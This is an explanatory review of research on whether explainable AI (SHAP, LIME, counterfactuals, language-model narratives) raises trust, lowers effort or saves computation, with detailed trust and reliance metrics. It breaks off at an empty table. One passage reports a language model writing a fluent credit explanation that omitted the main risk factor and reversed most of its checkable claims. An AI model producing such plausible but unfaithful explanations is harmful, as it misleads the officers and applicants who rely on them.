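# Do AI explanations raise trust, lower mental effort and save computation? The claims and the evidence

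## What explainable AI is and which benefits are claimed

Explainable AI (XAI) is the set of methods that show a person why an AI system gave a particular output, or how the system works in general. Early AI programs reasoned by explicit logical rules. According to *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019), such programs could provide a trace of their inference steps, but the traces fell short of what users needed. In modern machine learning, training adjusts thousands or even billions of numbers inside a model until its outputs fit the data. Engineers call such a model a black box because nobody can read from those numbers why it favoured, for example, one loan applicant over another.

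Supporters of XAI claim that it raises users' trust, reduces the mental effort of people who use or supervise AI, and lowers computational overhead. Whether any of these claims holds depends a good deal on what kind of explanation people get and what it is compared with.

### One refused loan, explained four ways

Lending is a common test case for XAI because the inputs are few and familiar, and researchers can judge a decision later by whether the borrower repaid. The model estimates an applicant's risk from their details and advises a loan officer to accept or refuse the application. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) works through one refusal from German Credit, a public data set of loan applications. The model put this applicant's risk at 70%, above the 25% limit for approval. With only those two numbers, the officer can't explain the refusal to the applicant or check whether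 the model has made a mistake.

A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its share in the output. For this applicant the length of the loan weighed most heavily towards refusal, a low checking account balance came next, and credit history counted in the applicant's favour. The scores came from SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a method that borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a joint gain among the players who produced it. SHAP treats the features as the players. It asks how much the expected output changes when one more feature becomes known, and averages that change over every order in which the features could arrive. The scores then add up exactly:

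f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Here f(x) is the model's output for this applicant, φ₀ is the average output over a reference group of applicants, and each other φ is the amount one feature adds to or subtracts from that average. In an invented example, the average risk is 30%. The loan's length adds 25 percentage points, the account balance adds 18, the credit history subtracts 8, and everything else adds 5, so the model's output for this applicant is 70%.

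LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is another attribution method. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for financial regulators published by the Bank for International Settlements, describes how it works. LIME changes the applicant's details slightly, runs the model again on the altered versions, and fits a simpler model to the results. The simpler model's weights serve as the explanation.

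A counterfactual explanation names a small change to the input that would have changed the output. The method searches the inputs that the model would accept for the one closest to the real application. For the refused applicant, the explanation might be that a loan over 18 months instead of 36 would have been approved (these figures, too, are invented). Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that such statements may suit laypeople better than technical explanations, and give the example of a mortgage that the bank would have approved if the customer's average debt had been 15% lower. Often, several different changes would each have reversed the decision. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, therefore used a program that searches for counterfactuals that differ from one another, and showed three for each application.

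Cau and Spano's experiment, in which 288 people each judged eight loan requests in the main session, also included example-based explanations. These show similar cases together with the model's output for them. Cau and Spano picked the three applications in the training data closest to the current one, after rescaling the features so that income would not outweigh the others just because its numbers are large. They highlighted every value that differed from the current application. The loan officer learns how the model treats comparable people, but has to work out alone which similarities mattered.

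Lastly, a language model can write the explanation as prose. Usually, a program gives it the prediction and the SHAP scores and instructs it to turn them into a readable account. The language model does not examine the credit model itself. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) compares such accounts with older template text, which repeats for each feature in turn that it "has a positive influence on the prediction" or a negative one. The language model's version reads as connected prose about what shaped the decision. For the refused applicant, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that longer loans raise the perceived risk of default, and added "on a more positive note" that the credit history had helped.

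### What an explanation covers, and whether it is true

All four are post-hoc explanations, which a separate procedure computes for a model that is already trained. The alternative is an inherently interpretable model, simple enough for people to read directly, such as a short decision tree or a sparse linear model. With a tree, the officer follows the branches from "loan longer than two years?" to "balance below 200 marks?" and arrives at the advice. Models quickly become unreadable as they grow. Cau and Spano's model was a random forest, which combines the outputs of 100 decision trees. An officer could follow any one of those trees, but not all 100 together. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite an estimate that people can take in only about seven rules or nodes.

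The usual argument against always using the short tree is that more complex models tend to be more accurate. Gunning and Aha drew a graph on which the most accurate techniques are the hardest to explain, with deep learning at one end and decision trees at the other. They called the graph notional, so it illustrates the supposed trade-off but is not evidence of its size.

Explanations also differ in scope. The officer assessing one applicant needs a local explanation, which accounts for a single output. A colleague who must approve the model before the bank uses it needs a global explanation, which describes how the model behaves across all applicants, such as whether loan length generally counts for more than income or whether the model relies on postcode. Some methods can provide both. If the bank averages the size of each feature's SHAP scores over thousands of applications, it can rank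 the features by their importance to the model as a whole. That ranking can still mislead about an individual, since a feature that hardly matters on average may have decided one case.

A faithful explanation matches what actually produced the model's output, while a plausible one only sounds right. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) describes a credit model that gave a borrower a 94% probability of default on a loan as large as the borrower's annual income. The loan's size was the main driver, with about three times the weight of the next feature. A language model received the correct attributions and wrote a fluent account whose wording would give a loan officer no cause for suspicion, but it never mentioned the loan's size. Three of the account's four checkable claims were also backwards. It said the borrower's age, income and purpose (a business venture) raised the risk,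 when the attributions showed that all three lowered it.

The account of the refused German applicant passed the same kind of check, with every value, sign and rank matching the SHAP scores. But that check doesn't show whether the scores match the model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that post-hoc methods may misrepresent a model's decision and that there is no universally accepted measure of an explanation's correctness. Errors can therefore enter a written explanation both when the attribution method approximates the model and when the language model puts the result into words. A short decision tree avoids both risks because the officer reads the model itself.

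### Who makes the three claims

Much of the current interest in XAI goes back to a research programme that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran from 2017 to 2021. Eleven teams built explainable systems and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. DARPA's programme page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, gives the aim as enabling people to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" their artificial partners.

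Appropriate trust means following a model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Cau and Spano's model was right about roughly 83% of the applications in its test data, so an officer with ideally placed trust would follow it on those and overrule it on the other 17%. If an explanation persuades her to follow the model every time, her trust has risen, but she now accepts all its mistakes as well. The word "appropriately" was missing when Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) reviewed the programme at its end. Their abstract gave the goal as helping users to "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI systems.

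Papers often claim that explanations build trust. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, whose paper gives their own views and not the bank's, call explainability essential for "transparency, accountability, regulatory compliance and consumer trust". Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, write that black-box methods need explanations "to gain the trust of users", but warn that both too much and too little trust lead to misuse. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, set out to test the "commonly held assumption" that explaining AI inherently boosts trust.

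Fewer people claim that explanations lower mental effort, and those who do mainly study operators and interfaces. Apak (2026), in *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload*, draws on earlier literature to state that explainability "can reduce unnecessary cognitive workload". The reasoning is that an explanation saves an operator from having to work out the reason for a warning. But she must also read the explanation, so *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) makes the benefit depend on careful design. It quotes an expert who says that, without such design, someone who has "30 plots slapped down" in front of them ends up overwhelmed and angry at the AI. Mental effort was not a prominent early concern for DARPA. Gunning and Aha's framework for judging explanations has headings for user satisfaction, understanding, task performance,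 trust and the correction of errors, but none for workload.

The claim that explanations save computation is harder to trace to a source. DARPA's stated goals do not include it, and neither does Pérez-Cruz and colleagues' list of what explainability is essential for. "Reduced computational overhead" is also ambiguous. It may mean that explanations take little computation to produce, or that engineers can use them to make the model smaller. Suppose the SHAP scores for thousands of past applications show that four of the model's eleven inputs hardly ever matter. The bank could then train a model on the remaining seven, and each later prediction might take slightly less computation.

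### With an explanation, compared with what?

The fair way to measure the benefit of XAI is to compare it with AI-only support, in which people see the AI's output without an explanation. Suppose, using made-up figures, that loan officers decide correctly in 60% of cases on their own, in 75% when they see the model's advice, and in 76% when they see the advice and an explanation. The explanation adds one point. Comparing the officers who have explanations with those who have no AI would show a gain of 16 points, but 15 of those come from the advice.

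This matters in practice too. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled experiments that compared explained AI advice with unaided decisions (4,589 participants) and with AI advice alone (7,706 participants). People with explained advice did clearly better than people without AI, but only slightly better than people who had the advice alone. Good experiments therefore include both baselines. Cau and Spano had a group without AI, a group with AI-only support, and one group for each style of explanation: attributions, counterfactuals, examples and if-then rules.

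The same reasoning applies to trust and mental effort, since an accurate model may increase trust or reduce effort even without explanations. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of the field, cites an experiment in which people took explanations as a general sign of competence and did not weigh what each one contained. If that is right, a difference in trust between people who get AI support with explanations and people who get it without them shows that having an explanation matters, but not that its content does. To test the effect of content, an experimenter needs another group that gets a reduced or empty explanation. DARPA's plan partly did this by including a condition in which the system gave only partial explanations.

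The claim that explanations save computation can mean different things, and each meaning needs its own baseline. A post-hoc explanation is computed in addition to the prediction, so it cannot reduce the computation needed for a single piece of advice. LIME, for instance, needs one model evaluation (one run of the model on one input) for every altered application it tries. At best, a post-hoc explanation takes less computation than another explanation of similar quality. If the claim is that explanations help engineers shrink a model, the comparison should be with a model that they shrank to the same size by ordinary means, and it should include the computation used for the explanations.

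Researchers report such comparisons in a few standard forms. The standardized mean difference (SMD) is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. If officers with explanations rate their trust at 5.0 on average, officers with AI-only support rate theirs at 4.6, and the standard deviation is 1.0, the SMD is 0.4. A 95% confidence interval is a range around an estimate, computed by a procedure that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. An interval that includes an SMD of zero is consistent with the explanation having no effect. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely two measures rise and fall together.

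Atf and Lewis, for example, pooled 90 studies to estimate the correlation between explainability and trust. Such a correlation can be measured without an AI-only group. It could arise because officers who already trust a model judge its explanations more favorably, rather than because the explanations increased their trust.

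## How trust and reliance are measured

Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour, and trustworthiness is a property of the system. A loan officer trusts a credit model if she expects it to help her make a decision when the outcome is uncertain and a mistake would do harm. She relies on the model when she follows its advice. The model is trustworthy if it deserves her trust, which depends above all on how often it is right. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, trace the most common definition of trust in AI to a 2004 article by Lee and See on automation, which ties trust to situations of uncertainty and vulnerability.

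People can rely on advice without trusting its source. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client who doesn't trust a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. Someone who generally trusts an adviser can also reject one recommendation as mistaken. Experimenters can observe reliance directly, but they usually have to ask people about trust.

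### Trust questionnaires

Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it by questionnaire. People rate how much they agree with statements about the system, and the researchers average the ratings into a score.

Madsen and Gregor published the Human-Computer Trust scale in 2000. It has 25 statements in five groups: perceived reliability, perceived technical competence, perceived understandability, faith, and personal attachment. Two of the statements are "The system performs reliably" and "The system has sound knowledge about this type of problem built into it". Both are judgements about the system's qualities, so they measure something closer to perceived trustworthiness than to willingness to depend on the system.

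Two questionnaires are called Trust in Automation. AI researchers most often use the one by Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000). Seven of its 12 statements express trust ("The system is dependable") and five express distrust, and people rate each from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The other, from Körber's *Theoretical Considerations and Development of a Questionnaire to Measure Trust in Automation* (2019), has 19 statements divided among six scales, including the system's competence, its predictability and the intentions of its developers. Only two of the 19 are directly about trust in the system.

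Many researchers write their own questions instead. Schemmer and colleagues used four statements adapted from older scales, including "I think I can trust the AI" and "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind".

Critics object to how the standard questionnaires were developed and how researchers now use them. An expert review in HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) notes that Jian and colleagues tested single words but published full sentences, and did not report how they turned the words into sentences. The same database's review of Körber's questionnaire, *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), notes that he added two statements after completing the analysis. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications reword the questionnaire they borrow, for instance from "the system" to "the artificial intelligence", and say that researchers rarely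 check whether the altered version still works. Researchers usually haven't checked whether home-made questions and single ratings work either, and these often appear in only one study.

Scharowski and colleagues tested how well Jian's questionnaire measures trust in AI, using 1,485 participants. Each participant watched two videos, one of a chatbot and one of an automated vehicle. The AI worked well in one video and failed in the other. The failing chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the failing vehicle seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. Average trust was 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one. Answers to the trust and distrust statements were not exact opposites, although the original design assumed they would be. Their correlation was −0.70, whereas Jian and colleagues had found about −0.95.

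The usual practice of reversing the distrust ratings and averaging all 12 can therefore give people with very different attitudes nearly the same score. Suppose one officer has never used the credit model, has no opinion of it, and marks 4 on every statement. Another strongly trusts it with car loans but strongly distrusts it with business loans, and marks 6 on every trust and distrust statement. Their combined scores are 4.0 and 4.3. Scharowski and colleagues recommend reporting trust and distrust separately, but concede that the split between them could also arise because people may respond differently to negatively worded statements. Questionnaires made for AI have also begun to appear. *Human and AI Trust* (2025), for example, presents one that measures laypeople's trust in medical systems.

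### Measures of reliance

Three common measures need only the AI's outputs, the person's final decisions and the correct answers:

agreement rate = outputs followed ÷ all outputs

overreliance = wrong outputs followed ÷ all wrong outputs

underreliance = correct outputs rejected ÷ all correct outputs

In an invented example, an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. The same user works through the questions twice, once with only the AI's answers and once with explanations as well. Because each question has only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong answer always produces a correct decision.

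| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs followed (of 80) | 76 | 78 |
| Wrong outputs followed (of 20) | 14 | 17 |
| Agreement rate | 90% | 95% |
| Overreliance | 70% | 85% |
| Underreliance | 5% | 2.5% |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 82 | 81 |

With explanations, the user accepted two more correct outputs and three more wrong ones, and so made one more mistake overall. A study that measured only agreement would report this five-point rise as a success. Measuring only accuracy would show the small loss but not its cause. If accepting a wrong output does more harm than rejecting a correct one, as it may when the output is "no tumour", the explanations did more harm than one extra mistake in a hundred decisions suggests.

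None of these measures shows whether the AI changed the user's mind. Someone who would have answered "yes" anyway also counts as following a "yes" from the AI. Many experimenters therefore ask for a first answer, show the AI's output, and then ask for a final answer. *Knowing About Knowing*, a 2023 paper on people who overrate their own competence, defines the switch rate from such data:

switch rate = first answers changed to match the AI ÷ first answers that differed from the AI

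For numerical answers, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a counterpart called the weight of advice, which measures how far people move from their first estimate towards the AI's. Suppose an officer puts an applicant's risk at 20%, sees the model's estimate of 40% and changes the answer to 30%. The officer has moved half the distance, so the weight is 0.5.

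The switch rate still mixes good changes of mind with bad ones. Schemmer and colleagues separate them with a pair of measures, and count only cases in which the first answer and the AI's output differ:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after correct advice ÷ all wrong first answers followed by correct advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers followed by wrong advice

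Both measures equal 1 for a person who always switches to the AI's answer when only the AI is right and always keeps their own when only they are right. In the example, suppose the user's first answers were right in 60 of the 80 cases where the AI was right and in 10 of the 20 where it was wrong, and that the user never changes an answer the AI agrees with. Without explanations, the user corrected 16 of the 20 wrong first answers where the AI was right, and kept 6 of the 10 right ones where it was wrong, so relative AI reliance was 80% and relative self-reliance was 60%. With explanations, the user corrected 18 of 20 (90%) but kept only 3 of 10 (30%). The switch rate rose from 67% to 83%, which could look like an improvement if it were the only measure reported.

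Schemmer and colleagues measured relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance in 199 people who had to spot fake hotel reviews. Everyone saw the AI's verdict, and about half also saw the words that had counted most towards it. Relative AI reliance was 30% without this explanation and 39% with it, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance hardly differed (72% and 69%). Reported trust hardly differed either (4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale), so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the change in behaviour.

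Even a score for appropriate reliance can mislead if it combines cases where the advice is right with cases where it is wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which adding explanations raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7% of cases) as without (40.0%). The explanations made them somewhat more willing to follow advice in general, and there was no sign that they got better at telling right advice from wrong.

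### Reported trust and reliance in the same experiment

*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) measured both trust and reliance in an online experiment with 300 participants, 298 of whom were included in the analysis. Participants imagined that they worked in a university's student support office. Each used data on grades, exams, family background and tuition payments to judge whether 15 real second-year students would graduate or drop out. An AI system gave a prediction for every student.

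Spillner and colleagues simulated the AI because real models were more than 95% accurate on these data, and following them blindly would nearly always have given the right answer. They fixed the predictions in advance and made 4 of the 15 wrong, for an accuracy of 73%. In a pilot study, people working alone were about 70% accurate.

Half the participants saw the prediction immediately (the one-step workflow). The others first made their own decision, then saw the prediction and could change their minds (the two-step workflow). Within each group, about half also received a simple feature attribution, which named the three items of student data that best fitted the prediction and highlighted them in green or red. Nobody learned during the task whether a decision had been correct. Afterwards, everyone filled in a shortened Human-Computer Trust questionnaire on a five-point scale.

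Reported trust averaged 3.22, slightly above neutral, and people agreed with 73% of the predictions. The correlation between the two was only 0.25 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.35), so differences in reported trust account for about 6% of the variation in agreement. The correlation may be weak partly because people whose hunches match the AI's predictions often agree with it whether or not they trust it. But the switch rate, which leaves out cases where a person's first answer already matched the AI's, also had a correlation of 0.25 with reported trust, so shared hunches can't be the whole explanation. Chance also plays some part, since 15 decisions give only a rough measure of anyone's habits, and this noise brings correlations closer to zero.

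*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a higher correlation, 0.425, between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice. Its questionnaire covered trust and people's intention to believe the system, which may be closer to behaviour than opinions about competence are. Stated reliance still accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice.

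Participants in the two-step workflow, who made a first decision before seeing the AI's prediction, accepted significantly more of the wrong predictions than those in the one-step workflow (p = 0.001). An earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues had found the opposite, which is the effect designers hope for when they make users think first. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on a case were more open to the AI's prediction. In the two-step group, accuracy was 67% before people saw the prediction. Final accuracy across the experiment was 73%, the same as the AI's alone.

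Explanations had no significant overall effect on reported trust, agreement or overreliance. Their effect on reported trust depended on the workflow:

| Average reported trust (1 to 5) | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| One-step workflow | 3.25 | 3.09 |
| Two-step workflow | 3.20 | 3.34 |

Trust was slightly lower with explanations when people saw the prediction immediately, but slightly higher when they made their own decision first. Each difference is about a quarter of a standard deviation, but the interaction between explanations and workflow was statistically significant (p < 0.01). A researcher who tested only one workflow might have concluded that explanations build trust or that they undermine it, depending on which workflow they chose.

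Participants in the experiment had nothing at stake, and each saw only four wrong predictions. The explanations came from simple rules rather than a working model, so they couldn't have revealed a systematic weakness in the AI. The finding about overreliance therefore needs repeating with a real system and people who do such work for a living. The weak link between reported trust and reliance is less surprising, since earlier studies that Spillner and colleagues cite found a weak correlation or none.

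### Why results are hard to pool

Researchers do not agree on what counts as trust. Scharowski and colleagues treat it as an attitude, while Schemmer and colleagues define it for their experiment as a belief in the AI's integrity, benevolence, trustworthiness and predictability. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes it as a willingness to accept vulnerability. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how experiments measure these concepts, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found that some researchers also use "trust" to mean behaviour, or a mixture of behaviour and opinion. They found that researchers often use "appropriate trust" and "appropriate reliance" interchangeably.

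Raees and Papangelis started from 729 search results and kept 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance, overreliance or underreliance from people's decisions. The measures varied widely. Sixteen experiments reported accuracy, 13 reported overreliance, 10 reported relative AI reliance, and eight each reported underreliance, agreement rate and switch rate. To measure reported trust, five used a Trust in Automation questionnaire and four used a simple trust rating. The review left out experiments without a behavioural measure of appropriate reliance, so it doesn't cover the many that only ask people how much they trust an AI.

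Studies also calculate overreliance in different ways. Ten of the 22 experiments took what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which counts every accepted wrong output as overreliance. Another ten followed Schemmer and colleagues, who count only cases where wrong advice turned a right first answer into a wrong one. The remaining two assessed whether the AI's influence on the final decision was beneficial or harmful. In the invented example, the user without explanations followed 14 of 20 wrong outputs, so overreliance is 70% on the traditional view. But in 10 of those 14 cases, the user had made the same mistake before seeing the output. By Schemmer and colleagues' count, overreliance is 40%, because the AI misled the user in 4 of the 10 cases where the user's first answer was right. The formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides those 4 cases by all 30 cases where the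 user and the AI initially disagreed, which gives 13%.

Of the 22 experiments, 20 asked participants to make a first decision before seeing the AI's advice, because the newer measures can't be calculated without one. If Spillner and colleagues' result holds more widely, this procedure changes how much people rely on the AI and whether explanations raise their trust. Users of many real systems see the advice at once, so they may behave differently.

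The experiments also differed in their participants, AI systems and tasks. Twenty used laypeople or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI. The tasks ranged from sorting leaves to judging whether a defendant would reoffend.

Pooling results across studies can fix only some of these differences in measurement. A standardized mean difference puts a five-point scale and a seven-point scale into the same unit, but it cannot make an opinion about a system's competence comparable to a count of accepted errors. Raees and Papangelis found seven experiments in which an intervention (an explanation, a second opinion, a pause for thought) improved appropriate reliance, five in which it worsened it and six with no clear effect. With so many definitions in use, some of that disagreement may come from the measures rather than the interventions.

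## Whether explanations raise the trust people report

On the usual account, an explanation makes people feel they understand how the model reached its output, and this feeling makes them more willing to trust it. For example, a loan officer who learns that the length of the loan and the low account balance weighed most in the model's output can compare those reasons with her own experience. If they seem sensible, she will probably trust the output more.

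Either step can fail. A chart of SHAP scores may leave her as puzzled as before. Or she may understand from the chart that the model refused the applicant because of a postcode, in which case her trust ought to fall. She may also feel that she understands the model when she doesn't, and a questionnaire measures only that feeling.

### Testing the two steps

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tested this account with 128 people. Participants looked at seven charts and images from XAI methods such as SHAP and LIME, for cases that included credit risk, a patient's risk of death and a faulty circuit board. They saw each one twice, once with only a short description of the case and once with an added explanation in plain language. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the explanations from the images and some background on each model. Some participants saw all seven with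 the explanations first, and others saw all seven without them first. Each time, they rated from 1 to 5 how well they understood the model and how much they trusted its prediction.

With the added text, average understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 and average trust from 3.76 to 4.01. Both increases were statistically significant (p < 0.001), but neither was large. Truss and colleagues report the rise in trust as 0.39 standard deviations of the participants' individual changes. It is about 0.27 standard deviations of the ratings themselves, the measure used in an ordinary SMD. Trust rose in all seven cases, and the rise was statistically significant in six. In an earlier round with 63 other people and texts from an older model, GPT-4o, trust rose by a similar amount, 0.30 points.

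To find out whether felt understanding accounted for the rise in trust, Truss and colleagues used a mediation analysis. This divides the total effect into an indirect part, which runs through understanding, and a direct part, which does not:

total effect = (effect on understanding × link from understanding to trust) + direct effect

0.255 = (0.351 × 0.682) + 0.016

The text raised understanding by 0.351 points, and participants tended to gain 0.682 points of trust for each extra point of understanding. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect on trust of 0.239 points (95% confidence interval 0.115 to 0.380), or about 94% of the total effect. The direct effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

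This result fits the two-step account but doesn't prove it. The experimenters controlled who saw the text and when, but not how well people felt they understood the model. Someone who liked the text might have rated both their understanding and their trust higher. The analysis would also give much the same result if people first trusted the prediction and then decided they must have understood it. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that a logical-sounding text may create an illusion of understanding, and they did not test what participants had actually understood.

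The texts also contained more than explanations. GPT-5.6 Sol had instructions to present each chart as an aid to human decisions and to mention any relevant gains in accuracy. The text about the circuit board therefore ended with a result from an earlier study, in which such images had helped inspectors find 93% of defects instead of 82%. That result is a good reason to trust the system, but it doesn't explain why the model flagged this particular board. The circuit board was one of the two cases with the largest gains in trust.

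Trust rose most among participants who seldom used XAI tools, which would make sense if the text helped people who struggle to read the charts. The sample was unusual, though, as about 59% said they used such tools at least weekly. Only 75 of the 128 participants passed all the checks for attention and honesty, but trust rose by 0.28 points among them, so inattention doesn't seem to explain the result. Everyone saw an XAI chart in both conditions, so the experiment measured the benefit of adding readable text to a chart. It can't show how much trust the charts themselves added, because no group received AI support without any explanation.

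### The correlation across 90 studies

Atf and Lewis searched three databases for research on explainability and trust from 2017 to 2024, found 1,305 studies and kept 90. The pooled correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196 (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218) in a random-effects model, which allows the true correlation to differ between studies. A fixed-effect model, in which the true correlation is the same for every study, gave 0.204.

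Squaring 0.196 gives about 0.04, so differences in explainability account for about 4% of the variation in trust. Atf and Lewis call the correlation moderate in their abstract but weak in their results. It is weak by the usual scale, which they give in their results, where 0.1 to 0.3 is weak and 0.3 to 0.5 is moderate. Much else affects trust, including who made the system. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped create a tool that calculated their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed account of how it worked, but they trusted it mainly because researchers had built it rather than a for-profit company.

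Results also varied across the 90 studies. Atf and Lewis report an I² of 78%, which means that about 78% of the variation in results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. They estimate that the true correlations have a variance of 0.009, or a standard deviation of about 0.095. If those correlations follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie between roughly 0.01 and 0.38. The connection between explainability and trust therefore ranges from almost none in some settings to moderate in others, so the average is a poor guide to what will happen with a particular system and its users.

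Atf and Lewis report the random-effects result twice, with different figures. Their table gives the correlation of 0.196 and the interval above, with a Z-value (the estimate divided by its standard error) of 17.1. A few paragraphs later, they give a correlation of 0.194, an interval of 0.174 to 0.210 and a Z-value of 7.68. A Z-value of 7.68 would imply a much wider interval, from about 0.14 to 0.24. The figures in the table agree with one another, so they are probably correct. The correlation is weak in both sets of figures.

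It is also unclear what some of the studies contributed. Atf and Lewis say they excluded qualitative and mixed studies that reported no statistics, yet they count 30 of the 90 studies as measuring trust by qualitative methods such as interviews and observation. Those 30 may have met this rule by reporting some statistics, but Atf and Lewis don't explain how an interview study yielded a correlation between explainability and trust. The studies also covered a broad range of subjects, and 17 focused on data governance and ethics.

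Even flawless correlations would not show that explanations cause trust. People who already trust a system may rate its explanations more highly, and a well-designed interface may improve their opinion of both. Atf and Lewis nevertheless conclude that explainability "does indeed bolster trust". Only experiments that give explanations to some people and not others, or to the same people at some times and not others, can test that claim.

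### Clinicians and other users

Doctors are a useful group to study because they have their own expertise and a wrong decision can harm a patient. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, reviewed research published up to March 2023. They screened 778 articles and found only ten that measured how explanations affected the trust of practising clinicians. Explanations raised trust in five studies and had no significant effect in three, although the reviewers describe one of those three as inconclusive in their discussion. In the other two, explanations raised or lowered trust depending on factors such as the form of the explanation.

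Five of the ten studies support the claim, but this count gives a study of two doctors the same weight as a survey of 295 people. Several of the positive results are also weak. Kumar and colleagues asked only ten doctors about a system for classifying brain tumours. Martínez-Agüero and colleagues did not clearly report how many clinicians they asked or how they measured trust. In the study by Evans and colleagues, 70% of pathologists agreed when asked directly whether the explanations had increased their trust. A direct question like this is more likely to prompt agreement than separate ratings with and without explanations. By contrast, Gaube and colleagues studied 223 physicians who read X-rays and found that marking the relevant area of the image made no meaningful difference to their confidence in their diagnoses. Rosenbacke and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be moderate or higher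 in all ten studies.

The two studies with mixed results, both by Naiseh and colleagues, suggest why the effect varies. Some physicians and pharmacists skipped explanations that seemed long, redundant or irrelevant to the case. Others misunderstood the explanations or read them only to confirm what they already thought. Clinicians found explanations based on examples and counterfactuals easier to understand than the other kinds, but did not think the system more competent because of them.

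In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) tested explanations in a setting closer to everyday clinical work. Eight professionals marked arousals, or brief disruptions of sleep, in patients' overnight recordings. They worked alone, with an AI that only marked likely arousals, and with the same AI plus explanations. The explanations included the AI's confidence and the signals, such as brain activity or breathing, that had most influenced its markings. On a scale from 1 to 10, the professionals' average trust in the AI was 7.3 without explanations and 8.8 with them. They rated their confidence in their own unaided scoring at 8.4.

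That is a large difference, but it comes from eight people who answered a questionnaire after using both versions, so they knew what they were comparing. For at least one of them, called HU-5 in the paper, the trust was misplaced. HU-5 wrote that the AI's marks were 95% correct, but on two of the recordings, only 73 of the AI's 210 marks matched a consensus that Kraft and colleagues built from the judgements of nine human scorers. HU-5 accepted so many of the AI's suggestions that false marks rose from 156 to 236. Explanations can't be the only cause, because in one session without them HU-5 checked only the places that the AI had marked.

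Results from outside medicine are no more consistent. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports higher scores on Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire with every type of explanation it tested (rules, visual displays and ordinary language). But scores also rose for familiarity with such systems and for people's general tendency to trust automation, which is meant to be a fairly stable trait. An explanation of one system shouldn't change either much, so some of the increase may have come from using the system for longer or answering the same questions again.

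Sunny (2025), in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, found much larger differences in a simulated loan task. Average trust was 2.98 out of 5 without an explanation, 3.51 with a list of important features and 4.22 when people could question the system about its reasons. But only 15 people took part, and each saw one of four types of support, so each group had about four people. One or two unusually trusting participants could raise a group's average by half a point or more.

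Explanations can also lower trust. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) concerns software that chooses its actions from stored beliefs, desires and intentions. People who received a full explanation of its choice trusted the system less than people who received none, although the system was trustworthy. A contrastive explanation, which covers only why the system chose one action rather than another, produced more trust than the full version. The suggested reason is that the full explanations were too long or complex. If so, a more complete explanation can fail at the first of the two steps, because people do not feel they understand.

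### Trust without good reason

An experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues suggests that the content of a reason may matter less than having one. A researcher asked to go ahead of people in line for a photocopier. When the researcher wanted to copy only a few pages, 60% of people agreed if they heard no reason, and 94% agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the researcher said "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone in line. Psychologists call such an empty reason placebic, after the placebo pill that contains no drug.

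Eiband, Buschek and colleagues repeated the idea with a nutrition app in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). Thirty people used the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. It recommended salad for lunch to all of them. Ten people received no explanations, and another ten received empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm". The app told the last ten that it used the mother's details to calculate her calorie and nutrient needs, and it told them how certain it was about each meal.

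| People out of 10 in each group | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
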